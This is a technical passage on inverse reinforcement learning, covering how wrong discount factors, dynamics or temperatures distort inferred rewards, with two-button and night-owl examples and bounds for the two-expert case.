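The advantage in the third column is 1 − 0.007M, so the ranking reverses once M exceeds 143. If the learner had assumed 0.909 instead of 0.90, M would have to exceed 1,429. A smaller error makes the reversal less plausible, because the reversal then requires a more extreme reward, but the data never rule it out.

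Theorem 4 of Skalse and Abate generalises the example to any model that is unaffected by potential shaping at the model's own discount factor. Such models include optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the entropy-regularised model. If actions have some influence on the next state, any difference between the assumed and true discount factors rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor we use to compare the rewards.

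The proof relies on the fact that the discount factor used for the comparison must differ from at least one of the assumed and true discount factors. If it differs from the assumed one, as in the table, the learner cannot distinguish some shaping term from its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders, so Condition 2 fails. The same ambiguity makes transfer unreliable even with a perfect model.

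Two experts can behave identically even though their rewards are opposite when compared at a discount factor other than the true one. At γ = 0.90, the night owl stays up late half the time, and so does a counterpart with exactly opposite tastes. A learner who assumes 0.91 concludes that neither cares about anything. At 0.91, however, the night owl's reward slightly favours early nights and the counterpart's slightly favours late ones. The true rewards are at distance 1 from each other, so any single reward inferred for both is at least 0.5 from one of them.

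### Slightly wrong dynamics

Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose the learner thinks that an action leads to s₁ with probability 0.90 and to s₂ with probability 0.10. If the reward for reaching s₁ rose by 100 and the reward for reaching s₂ fell by 900, the learner would calculate that the action's expected reward was unchanged. If the true probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, the expected reward actually falls by 10. The reward would fit the behaviour just as well if both changes were a thousand times larger.

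Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 5) that if a model is unaffected by S'-redistribution, described earlier, then any error in the dynamics rules out a guarantee better than 0.5, even if the error concerns only one action in one state.

They also give a less artificial example, on a grid whose edges wrap around. On firm ground, an agent that chooses to go right moves one square to the right. On slippery ground, it is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right, and the other three directions work in the same way. Here is a pair of rewards that an observer of the slippery grid cannot tell apart:

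| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| straight left | −1 | 1 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, under both rewards, choosing right yields 1 on average, choosing left yields −1, and choosing up or down yields 0. On firm ground the agent never moves diagonally, so it goes right under reward A and left under reward B.

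Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, as it does in the theorems of Cao and colleagues. Joar Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that wrong dynamics might do less harm under this restriction. But potential shaping survives it, as Skalse and Abate had noted in 2023, and shaping also involves the dynamics. If the learner assumes T̂ instead of T, shaping leaves a spurious term of

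γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T̂(s'|s,a)) φ(s').

Suppose the person who enjoys late nights now has a discount factor of 0.90, which the learner knows. A late night leads to a rested day with probability 0.20, but the learner believes it is 0.21. Under the inferred reward and the true dynamics, the advantage of staying up late is 1 − 0.009M, which becomes negative once M exceeds 111. So the restriction removes the assumption behind Theorem 5, but a small error in the dynamics can still reverse the ranking.

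### Small errors in the observed policy

A learner with a perfect model still has to estimate the policy from a limited number of choices. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small change in the policy, of size at most δ, can lead the learner to infer a reward more than ε from the true one. They prove that a model rules this out if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart (Theorem 2). They also prove that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ when the distance between rewards is STARC and the distance between policies resembles Euclidean distance (Theorem 3).

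This happens because a tiny reward and its negative produce almost the same policy. If λ = 1, a person who receives 0.01 for every early night and −0.01 for every late one goes to bed early 50.5 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite reward does so 49.5 percent of the time. The learner would need to observe about 40,000 evenings for the share of early nights to differ from one half by two standard errors.

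Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such an example is not very worrying by itself, since few experts care so little about everything. But they show that considering only rewards of a certain size does not solve the problem, because we can add the same large shaping term to both rewards. The new rewards are large and still produce almost the same policy, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

For the entropy-regularised model, limiting the size of the standardised reward from both above and below does guarantee that policies that are close enough come from rewards that are close. The upper limit is necessary because a huge reward makes the expert's choices almost deterministic, and a learner can then no longer tell how strong the expert's preferences are. The lower limit excludes rewards under which all policies do almost equally well, so the learner has to know in advance that the choice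 of policy matters substantially to the expert.

### How much the worst case matters

A model fails the definition if there is a single bad pair of rewards, even if the learner would do well for almost every other pair. The theorems do not show how often a real learner would go badly wrong.

Skalse first replies that the problem does not depend on the true reward being unusual. The earlier result on transfer, that rewards which explain a policy equally well can be as far apart as the STARC scale allows, holds for every policy the learner might observe, and Skalse and Abate prove the same for a change in the dynamics. Skalse's second reply concerns algorithms that favour certain rewards, such as small or simple ones. If two rewards that fit a policy under the assumed model are a distance D apart, whichever reward the algorithm chooses is at least D/2 from one of them, and that one could be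 the true reward.

These replies are correct, but the one about the true reward still allows the algorithm to choose badly, and the one about the algorithm still allows the true reward to be unfavourable. In practice there is often some reason to restrict both. A learner that rules out rewards in which a good night's sleep is worth 143 late nights would get the ranking right in the table above, provided that the true reward is not one of them.

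Skalse and Abate accept that a joint restriction can help. If only one transition in the environment has a non-zero reward, assuming the wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. Skalse also constructs an environment where the expert's only meaningful choice comes at the start and all reward arrives on the second step. A wrong discount factor then multiplies every relevant value by the same amount, just as a wrong temperature would.

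Skalse describes this second example as rather contrived, and argues that a restriction generally helps only if it makes the error irrelevant or equivalent to one the model is already robust to. A restriction can also backfire if the true reward lies outside the permitted set. Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version that seems more useful. If the true reward is likely to be simple, the algorithm searches for simple rewards, and the model is robust among simple rewards, then the inferred reward is probably close to the true one. It is not yet known whether the usual models are robust among simple rewards.

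Another objection is that the results depend on the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate respond that any measure with the same link to worst-case loss agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so switching to another such measure would not restore the guarantee. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan obtained a linear error bound in 2022 using Euclidean distance, which Skalse and Abate reject for the reasons given earlier.

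Still, a large STARC distance does not always mean a large loss of reward, and the theorems cover large and small losses without distinguishing them. At γ = 0.91, the night owl's reward favours an early night by only 0.07, although its entries differ by as much as 16.3. Always going to bed early earns only 0.78 more in total than always staying up. A learner who thinks the night owl is indifferent is therefore at distance 0.5 from the truth, but can reduce their total reward by at most 0.78. By contrast, if an assistant follows the reward with M = 200 and sends the person in the table to bed early every night, that person loses 1 every evening, or about 11 in total, which is everything they could have gained.

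### Experts who do not discount exponentially

The theorem on discount factors compares two exponential discounters. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what a learner can infer from an expert who discounts this way if the learner knows exactly how the expert discounts.

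A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can change as time passes, so the learner also has to know how the discounter deals with that change. In the paper's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefit of exercise is 30 a step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises, a naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees the change and never joins.

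Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type, similar to the Boltzmann model. They consider only environments that always end within a limited number of steps, because hyperbolic discount weights add up to infinity. For the naive and sophisticated types, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

This leaves too much ambiguity to predict how the expert should act under another kind of discounting. Theorem 9 applies when the weight of the next step relative to the present one differs between the expert's discounting and the discounting for which the learner wants a policy. For every reward, there is then another that fits the same behaviour but leads to a different policy. The only requirement on the environment is that actions have some influence on what happens next.

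Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward one step away has half the weight of an immediate one, so the theorem rules out every exponential discount factor except 0.5. Theorem 8 shows that 0.5 also fails in some environments with at least three states, because a reward two steps away has a weight of 1/3 under the hyperbolic rule and 1/4 under the exponential one.

These results apply to a learner whose model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work, so there is no counterpart to Theorem 4 for a learner who fits an exponential model to a person who discounts hyperbolically. The results do show that using a more realistic model would not be enough to recover a reward that is safe to use under exponential discounting.

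### What changes with two experts

All these theorems concern one expert. Skalse and Abate mention that Cao and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by combining environments, but do not extend their own theorems to that case. The extension below builds on Skalse and Abate's proofs but does not come from their papers.

Suppose two experts have the same reward, dynamics and temperature but different discount factors, and the environments satisfy the rank condition. A shaping term that leaves one expert's behaviour unchanged will then alter the other's, unless the term is constant. The assumption behind Theorem 4 therefore fails, and so does its proof, which requires a shaping term and its negative to produce the same data while ranking policies in opposite orders. In the evening example, the second expert's behaviour would determine M, so the learner could no longer choose it freely.

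For a fixed true reward, the inferred reward then approaches the truth as the error in the assumed discount factors shrinks. A small enough error does not change the rank of the equations, and as long as the rank is unchanged, their least-squares solution varies continuously with the discount factors. With only one expert, the inferred reward need not approach the truth, because the learner can still return a badly wrong reward however small the error is.

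A guarantee that covers all rewards at once does not return, however. Take the two-button example, with true discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, and suppose the learner assumes 0.90 and 0.96. Let being in state B be worth 1 and pressing button B cost 0.945. The log-odds of pressing B are −0.045 for the first expert and 0.005 for the second. The learner solves

0.90a − c = −0.045 and 0.96a − c = 0.005,

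and obtains a = 0.833 and c = 0.795. At a discount factor of 0.95, the true reward favours pressing B by 0.005, while the inferred reward favours pressing A by 0.003. The STARC distance between them is 1.

If the learner had assumed 0.951, it would have ranked the buttons correctly for this reward. If being in B is still worth 1, it would rank them incorrectly only for costs between about 0.949 and 0.95. Even a tiny error reverses the ranking for some rewards, but only for those under which the buttons are almost equally good at 0.95. The second expert therefore limits reversals to a narrow band of true rewards, whereas with one expert a reversal could occur for any true reward.

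Theorem 3 still holds in full when two experts are observed. Its proof needs only a continuous model, and a pair of policies depends continuously on the reward, as a single policy does. If pressing the button carries no penalty, both experts press B about 50.2 percent of the time when being in B is worth 0.01, and about 49.8 percent of the time when it is worth −0.01. A tiny reward is therefore still hard to tell from its negative after observing both experts.

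Whether Theorem 5 carries over depends on the reward's inputs. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the second expert restricts shaping under slightly wrong dynamics just as it does under a slightly wrong discount factor. If the reward can also depend on the next state and both experts face the same dynamics, redistribution leaves both policies unchanged, even if their discount factors differ. Theorem 5 then applies in full, because Skalse states a version that covers any kind of data, including a pair of policies.

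Having two experts with different dynamics restricts how reward can be redistributed among an action's outcomes, because the expected reward must stay the same under both experts' probabilities. Such redistribution is impossible when an action has only two possible outcomes and the experts face different probabilities for them. With three or more outcomes, it is always possible, and a small error in the assumed dynamics may still reverse the ranking.

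Condition 3 of the definition also becomes harder to satisfy with two experts. Under slightly wrong assumptions, often no reward fits both experts exactly, and the model then fails the definition even if its best answer is close to the truth. Measuring the error in the least-squares answer directly is more informative in this case.

If two experts have the same temperature and the learner assumes the same wrong value for both, the error is harmless because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. If their temperatures differ but the learner assumes they are equal, the error does more than rescale the reward.

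## Calculating the reward recovered when one assumption is wrong

The equations for two experts can be solved with any assumed discount factors, temperature and dynamics, so solving them with a wrong value shows how that mistake changes the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues published the equations but did not use them this way. The calculations below apply them to new cases. In every calculation, the learner knows both policies exactly, so any error in the reward comes from the wrong assumption.

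Most of the numbers come from the two-button example, where pressing button A leads to state A and pressing button B leads to state B. As before, a is the reward for being in state B (truly 1), c is the cost of pressing button B (truly 0), and the log-odds of pressing B at temperature 1 are γa − c. Experts with discount factors γ of 0.90 and 0.95 therefore have log-odds of 0.90 and 0.95.

### A wrong discount factor

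Suppose the learner thinks the first expert's discount factor is 0.92 and has the second one right. It solves

0.92a − c = 0.90 and 0.95a − c = 0.95,

and obtains a = 1.67 and c = 0.63. An error of 0.02 has inflated the appeal of state B by two thirds and invented a dislike of pressing button B. If the learner assumes 0.97 for the first expert, it obtains a = −2.5 and c = −3.33. It now believes that the experts dislike being in B and go there only because they enjoy pressing the button.

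Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the recovered a equals the true difference between the discount factors divided by the assumed difference. This ratio is 0.05/0.03 in the first case and 0.05/(−0.02) in the second. An error that raises both assumed discount factors by 0.02 doesn't change their difference, so the learner recovers a = 1 and c = 0.02.

We can also picture this on a graph of c against a. Each expert's behaviour restricts the reward to a straight line whose slope is the assumed discount factor, and the inferred reward is the point where the two lines cross. Lines with slopes of 0.90 and 0.95 are nearly parallel, so tilting one of them slightly moves the crossing point a long way, while tilting both by the same amount hardly moves it.

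To see how these errors affect predictions in a new environment, suppose we swap the wires, so that button B leads to state A and button A to state B. The log-odds of pressing B become −γa − c. The table shows the learner's predictions for an expert with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Assumed discount factors | a | c | Predicted share of B presses after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 (the truth) | 1 | 0 | 28% |
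| 0.92 and 0.97 | 1 | 0.02 | 27% |
| 0.92 and 0.95 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 10% |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.33 | −0.63 | 58% |
| 0.97 and 0.95 | −2.5 | −3.33 | 99.7% |

The inferred preference is reversed in the last two rows. If the second discount factor is correct, this happens whenever the first is off by more than 0.05 in either direction.

A smaller change to the environment would not have revealed the problem. If the wires stay the same and the discount factor rises to 0.99, an expert presses B 73 percent of the time. The reward in the last row predicts 70 percent, even though it has the wrong sign for a. Accurate predictions in an environment close to the original ones are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

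#### Why the experts' behaviour cannot reveal the error

The same problem arises in any environment where the experts share the dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. Define

w = v₁ − v₂ and u = γ₂v₂ − γ₁v₁.

The two-expert equation then becomes

w(s) + Σ T(s'|s,a) u(s') = λ log(π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s)).

This equation contains no discount factor. If the actions differ enough to satisfy the condition in Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues, the learner can find w and u, apart from a constant, without assuming anything about the experts' patience. It needs the discount factors only to convert w and u back into value functions. If it assumes g₁ and g₂, the conversion is

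v̂₁ = (u + g₂w) / (g₂ − g₁) and v̂₂ = (u + g₁w) / (g₂ − g₁),

where the hats mark the learner's estimates. This works for any two different discount factors. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, v̂₁ gives a reward that explains the first expert and v̂₂ gives one that explains the second. The two rewards are the same, because v̂₁ and v̂₂ satisfy the two-expert equation.

For every pair of distinct discount factors, some reward fits both experts perfectly, regardless of the number of states and actions. If the policies differ, they can rule out only the assumption that the discount factors are equal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) likewise reports that when the discount factors are misspecified, the rewards that fit may not include the true one, even if the rank conditions of Cao and colleagues hold.

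#### The size of the error

If only the first discount factor is wrong, the recovered reward minus the true one is

[(g₁ − γ₁) / (γ₂ − g₁)] × [v₁(s) − γ₂ Σ T(s'|s,a) v₁(s')].

The first bracket is the learner's error divided by the difference it assumes between the experts. For an assumed value of 0.92 in the two-button example, this is 0.02/0.03, or two thirds. The value function v₁ is 1 higher in state B than in A, so the second bracket adds 1 for being in B and subtracts 0.95 for pressing B. Two thirds of these amounts are 0.67 and 0.63, the errors found above.

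The second bracket is a potential-shaping term at the second expert's discount factor. The wrong reward therefore still ranks all policies correctly in the second expert's environment, and any misranking occurs in other environments. The error disappears only if v₁ is constant, meaning the first expert does not care which state it is in.

The shortcut of dividing the true difference in discount factors by the assumed difference works when a button's effect does not depend on the current state. Suppose instead that each button works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the expert where it is. The expert then stays longer in both good and bad states, so changing its discount factor changes how much more B is worth than A. Assuming 0.92 instead of 0.90 for the first expert now gives a = 1.51 and c = 0.33, which agrees with the general formula.

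If the learner raises both discount factors by the same amount δ, its estimate of v₁ is wrong by δ(v₁ − v₂)/(γ₂ − γ₁). When the experts have nearly equal discount factors, the numerator's v₁ − v₂ is small as well as the denominator, which is why a shared error does little harm in the two-button example.

Mistakes of this kind can reverse a person's inferred preferences. Suppose a learner observes the night owl from the evening example at discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, but assumes they are 0.97 and 0.95. It infers that being rested is worth −25 instead of 10, and that a late night is 17 less enjoyable than an early one, when it is actually 6.3 more enjoyable. The learner would then expect the night owl to go to bed early almost every night after the baby arrives, when in fact they almost always stay up late.

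### A wrong temperature

A temperature error shared by both experts only rescales the reward, so the ranking of policies stays correct. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts whose behaviour, under every set of dynamics, fits a single reward close to the true one. This condition holds when all the experts share a small temperature error. Such an error still adds a loss at most proportional to the square of its relative size, and more demonstrations do not remove this loss.

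The ranking is right, but the agent still loses value because Villin and colleagues count the entropy bonus as part of its objective, so being too random or too careful lowers its total. The loss can be very small. If both experts in the two-button example have a temperature of 1.1 and the learner assumes 1, it obtains a = 0.91. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that acts on this reward at temperature 1 loses about 0.015 in total, compared with a difference of 19 between the best and worst policies.

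The outcome is much worse if only one expert's temperature is wrong. Suppose the first expert has a temperature of 1, the second has 1.1, and the learner assumes 1 for both. The discount factors are correct. The second expert's log-odds are now 0.95/1.1 = 0.864, so the learner solves

0.90a − c = 0.90 and 0.95a − c = 0.864,

and obtains a = −0.73 and c = −1.55. The second expert is more patient, which should make it press B more often, but its extra randomness more than cancels this effect. The learner sees a more patient expert pressing B less often and concludes that B must be a bad place to end up.

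If the wires are swapped again and an agent optimises this inferred reward, it will press B at every step in state A and stay there for ever. Under the inferred reward, pressing B is worth 1.55, while pressing A earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth −0.73. Under the true reward, A is the worst state, and pressing A at every step would have taken the agent to B and kept it there. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent loses 19, which is all it could have gained, and the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 1.

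A temperature difference much smaller than 10 percent is enough to cause this. An agent in the swapped environment makes the wrong choice when the second expert's temperature exceeds 1.028, and the recovered a becomes negative above 1.056. At 1.03, the second expert presses B 71.6 percent of the time instead of 72.1 percent. People who differ in patience may well also differ by 3 percent in how carefully they choose, so I would not treat equal temperatures as a safe default.

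The direction of the error depends on how the environments differ. Suppose both experts have a discount factor of 0.90, but the second expert's buttons fail 5 percent of the time and lead to the other state. Failures make pressing B less worthwhile, and extra randomness in the expert's choices also lowers the share of B presses. If the second expert has a temperature of 1.1 and the learner overlooks it, the learner attributes the whole drop to the failures. It then obtains a = 1.82 and c = 0.74, which exaggerates the appeal of B instead of reversing it.

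### Wrong dynamics

The unreliable buttons also show what happens when the learner has the dynamics wrong. Let both temperatures be 1 again. Pressing B instead of A now raises the second expert's chance of reaching state B by 0.90, since each button works 95 percent of the time. Its log-odds are 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, while the first expert's are still 0.90. A learner who puts the failure rate at 2.5 percent thinks that pressing B raises the chance by 0.95, and solves

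0.9a − c = 0.90 and 0.855a − c = 0.81,

which gives a = 2 and c = 0.9. The recovered a is the true failure rate divided by the assumed one. The last column of the table again shows the prediction after someone swaps the wires, this time for reliable buttons and a discount factor of 0.90.

| Assumed failure rate | a | c | Predicted share of B presses after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.6 | 0.03% |
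| 2.5% | 2 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 5% (the truth) | 1 | 0 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.5 | −0.45 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.68 | 61% |

A learner that underestimates how much the environments differ will overestimate how much the experts care about where they end up. Overestimating the difference has the opposite effect, because the learner expects a larger change in behaviour than it observes and infers that the experts care less about the destination and more about the button. In this example, overestimating the failure rate by more than a factor of two reverses the preference after the swap.

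Errors of this size are easy to make with limited data. If the learner estimates the failure rate from 100 presses, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so an estimate of 2.5 percent would not be unusual. After 2,000 presses, an estimate within two standard errors of the truth gives a value for *a* between about 0.84 and 1.24.

A learner who knows the exact failure rate still infers the wrong reward if the expert is mistaken about that rate. If the buttons fail 10 percent of the time but the second expert believes they fail 5 percent of the time, that expert's log-odds are 0.81. A learner who uses the correct rate then obtains a = 0.5 and c = −0.45.

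As with discount factors, a mistake about both experts tends to do less harm. Suppose the experts have discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, all the buttons fail 5 percent of the time, and the learner assumes they never fail. It infers a = 0.9 and c = 0, which understates the scale of the reward but is otherwise correct.

### Assuming a difference that does not exist

In the extreme case, the learner believes that the environments differ when the experts in fact face, or think they face, the same one. Their policies are then identical, so the right-hand side of the two-expert equation is zero. If the assumed environments are value-distinguishing, only constant value functions solve the equation, and Theorem 1 gives

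r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + constant.

In the two-button example, suppose both experts have a discount factor of 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.90 and 0.95. It then infers a = 0 and c = −0.9. The rank condition is meant to guarantee the right answer, but here it forces this wrong one. Assuming 0.90 and 0.900001 gives the same result, because the size of the assumed difference does not matter when the policies are exactly equal.

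The learner has now mistaken a long-term goal for an immediate one. The experts press B to reach state B, but the learner infers that they are rewarded for pressing the button itself. A learner would infer the same reward from one expert if it assumed that the expert never looks ahead. With two experts, however, the learner has passed a test for identification, which may seem to rule out every other reward.

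This reward works well in the experts' own environment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar mistake in algorithms that learn from people's choices between two short behaviour sequences. These algorithms usually assume that people compare the reward collected in each sequence. If people instead compare how far each sequence falls short of the best possible behaviour, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available. λ log π is the entropy-regularised counterpart of this advantage, since it equals Q − v.

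Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward preserves the set of optimal policies. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent maximizes its return by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the discount factor.

They also note that errors in a learned advantage can make its highest value in a state differ from 0. In tasks that end at a goal, the harm then depends on how much reward an agent can collect by going round a loop. If the total is positive, the agent may keep circling instead of finishing. The two-expert equations leave an additive constant undetermined, so choosing it badly creates the same risk in these tasks.

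The reward λ log π can give wrong predictions in a new environment. With v = 0, the discount factor and dynamics drop out of Theorem 1, so an entropy-regularised agent with this reward behaves the same way in every environment. If someone swaps the wires, the learner predicts that experts with a discount factor of 0.90 will still press B 71 percent of the time, but they would press it 29 percent of the time because it now leads to A.

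A false difference can arise when the environment changes and the expert does not notice. Suppose the night owl has not yet realised that, with a baby in the house, going to bed early no longer helps, so they still stay up late half the time. A learner that accounts for the broken nights treats bedtime as affecting only the pleasure of the evening, and infers that the person does not care about late nights. From this it infers that they do not care about being rested either. An assistant that acts on this conclusion might send the night owl to bed early every night, for a loss of 6.3 each evening.

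With limited observations, the two estimated policies will differ by chance, and the learner will divide that chance difference by the assumed difference in discount factors. With 1,000 presses from each expert and assumed discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the standard error of a is about 2. If the assumed discount factors differ by only 0.001, the standard error is nearly 100.

### When the data can reveal a mistake

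Observing one expert can never reveal a wrong assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the expert does not behave as the model assumes, the recovered reward is still well defined but may differ from the expert's own. Observing a second expert can sometimes reveal the error, because there may be no reward that fits both, a case that Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues allows for.

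How much the learner can test depends on the number of actions. There are |A| × |S| equations, and when the rank condition holds, 2|S| − 1 of them are independent. That leaves

(|A| − 2) × |S| + 1

surplus equations, which the data must satisfy if the assumptions are right. With two actions there is only one, however many states there are. Each further action adds |S| more. The random problems of Rolland and colleagues, with 18 states and 5 actions, have 55.

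The linear-quadratic control problem of Cao and colleagues shows this test geometrically. Each expert's behaviour restricts three of the reward's coefficients to a line in three-dimensional space, and two others to a line in a plane. Two lines in a plane cross unless they are parallel, so for those two coefficients a wrong assumption only moves the crossing point. Two lines in three dimensions usually don't meet, and then no reward fits both experts.

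The test cannot detect a wrong discount factor when the experts share the same dynamics. In the linear-quadratic problem, the two lines then lie in a common plane whichever discount factors the learner assumes, so they still cross. Surplus equations do not help detect this error, a shared temperature error, or an assumed difference between experts who are actually identical, because all three produce a perfect fit.

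The learner can detect a temperature error in one expert only if the reward has the right structure. Suppose both experts also get a reward of 0.5 for pressing the button of the state they are already in. Each expert's log-odds of pressing B are then higher in state B than in state A, by 1 divided by its temperature. Pressing a given button has the same consequences in both states, so these cancel from the comparison whatever the discount factor. If the temperatures are 1 and 1.1, the learner finds gaps of 1.00 and 0.91. No single reward can explain both gaps at equal temperatures, and their ratio gives the relative temperature of 1.1.

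The learner would need about 11,000 presses from each expert in each state to detect this difference at two standard errors. Without the habit, both gaps are zero at any temperature. The surplus equation then holds automatically, so the learner in the earlier example could infer that B was a bad state without finding a contradiction.

The experts' behavior can also show that the assumed dynamics are wrong. Suppose there is no habit, both experts have a discount factor of 0.90, and the second expert's buttons fail 5 percent of the time, but only in state A. This expert presses B 71.4 percent of the time in state B and 69.5 percent in state A, while the first expert presses it 71.1 percent of the time in both. If the learner assumes that failures are equally common in both states, no reward fits both experts. In the earlier example, failures were equally common in both states, and any assumed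 failure rate above 0 and below 50 percent gave a perfect fit.

Adding a third expert can reveal some errors in the assumed discount factors. If the new expert has a discount factor of 0.80, the three true values are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. When the learner assumes 0.80, 0.92 and 0.95 instead, the experts with true values of 0.80 and 0.95 give a = 1, while those with 0.90 and 0.95 give a = 1.67, so the three lines on the graph of c against a no longer meet at one point.

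But some large errors still go unnoticed. A learner who assumes discount factors of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.925 has halved every difference between the experts, yet the reward it infers, with a = 2 and c = 0.9, fits all three perfectly. In environments where patience changes the relative values of several states, fewer of these wrong combinations fit the data, which is one way data can help identify discount factors.

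Restricting the form of the reward provides further tests of the assumptions. Cao and colleagues show that only some policies are compatible with a reward that depends on the state alone. In the two-button example, this restriction sets c = 0. A learner who assumes discount factors of 0.92 and 0.95 then obtains a = 0.98 from the first expert and a = 1 from the second. Both values are close to the truth, but because they differ, at least one assumption is wrong.

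However, the restriction must be correct. If pressing B carries a penalty of 0.5, a learner who uses the right discount factors but assumes c = 0 infers 0.44 from one expert and 0.47 from the other. These estimates are close to each other, but both are less than half the true value of 1.

Even a clear contradiction does not show which assumption is wrong. An expert with a temperature of 1.1 behaves exactly like one with a temperature of 1 whose rewards are all 9 percent smaller. The mismatch in the habit example could therefore mean that the second expert chooses more randomly, or that its rewards are all slightly smaller. Only the first explanation keeps the assumption that the experts share a reward.

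## Bounds on the error and how different the environments must be

The rank condition is either met or not, and environments that barely differ can meet it. How much the environments magnify an error depends on the conditioning of the two-expert equations. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this conditioning by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest.

A singular value measures how strongly the equations respond to a particular change in the unknowns. If it is 0.04, changing the two value functions by 1 in the corresponding direction changes the equations by 0.04, so an error of 0.04 in the equations can move the solution by 1. The smallest singular value is always zero because the usual additive constant has no effect on the equations, so the relevant one is the second smallest.

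In the two-button example, the singular values are easy to work out:

| Discount factors | Second smallest singular value | Largest divided by second smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.95 | 0.59 | 4 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.065 | 42 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.037 | 74 |
| 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.0074 | 364 |

All four pairs pass the rank test.

### From a wrong assumption to a wrong value function

Suppose the learner sets up the two-expert equations with a wrong discount factor, temperature or transition matrix. The true value functions then no longer satisfy the equations exactly. Let the misfit be the Euclidean distance between the two sides when we insert the true value functions. Solving by least squares divides each component of the misfit by a singular value, so

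error in the value functions ≤ misfit / σ,

where σ is the second smallest singular value of the learner's own matrix. The error is the Euclidean distance over all states and both experts, and both it and the misfit leave out constants that don't affect behaviour.

For two mistakes from the previous section, this bound is about a third higher than the actual error, so most of the error comes from the small singular value. In the two-button example, the error in the value functions equals the error in a, the reward for being in state B. Assuming a discount factor of 0.92 instead of 0.90 for the first expert produces a misfit of 0.02 and lowers σ to 0.022, which gives a bound of 0.91. The actual error was 0.67. Overlooking the second expert's temperature of 1.1 produces a misfit of 0.086 and a bound of 2.35, while the actual error was 1.73.

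### Estimated dynamics

For errors in the dynamics, Rolland and colleagues worked out how far the matrix can move. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the difference between them can stretch a vector. The whole two-expert matrix is then within ε√(2|A|)·γmax of the true one, where |A| is the number of actions and γmax the larger discount factor. No singular value can move further than that. Their Theorem 8 therefore says that the true dynamics satisfy the rank condition whenever the estimated matrix has

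σ > ε √(2|A|) γmax.

Combining the same estimate with the bound above gives a result that the paper doesn't state:

error in the value functions ≤ ε √(2|A|) γmax ‖v‖ / σ,

where ‖v‖ is the size of the two true value functions together, after subtracting each one's average. Dividing by ‖v‖ turns this into a relative error, and Theorem 8 requires exactly that relative error to be below 1. A learner who only just passes the test knows that the reward is identifiable, but may have value functions that are 100 percent wrong. To guarantee an error below 10 percent, σ has to be ten times the threshold.

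With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, the two-button example passes the test if ε is below 0.019, which corresponds to knowing each button's failure rate to within about one percentage point. The test is cautious but not excessively so, because the rank condition fails if the second expert's buttons fail 2.6 percent of the time and the first expert's never do. In that case, pressing B raises the second expert's chance of reaching B by 0.947, and 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90, so the two experts behave identically under every reward.

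Inferring accurate values requires better knowledge of the dynamics. If the learner wrongly assumes that the second expert's buttons fail once in a thousand presses, it infers a = 1.04. The bound allows an error of up to 0.11.

Theorem 9 of Rolland and colleagues says how much data makes ε small. The learner draws N next states for each action, spread evenly over the starting states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated matrix is then within

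|S| √(L / 2N) + 2(|S| + 1)L / 3N, where L = log(|S||A|/δ),

of the true one. In the two-button example at 95 percent confidence, passing the test takes about 24,000 presses of each button in each environment. It takes about 530,000 if the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, and about 2.4 million if they are 0.90 and 0.95 but we want a relative error below 10 percent. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of states and with the inverse square of σ.

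These numbers are pessimistic because the theorem must hold for any dynamics. If the buttons never fail, 300 presses without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent at the same confidence. The dependence on σ is harder to avoid.

### An opposite reward that almost fits

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of two environments that pass the rank test but provide almost no information about the reward. Both environments have two states, numbered 0 and 1, and two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

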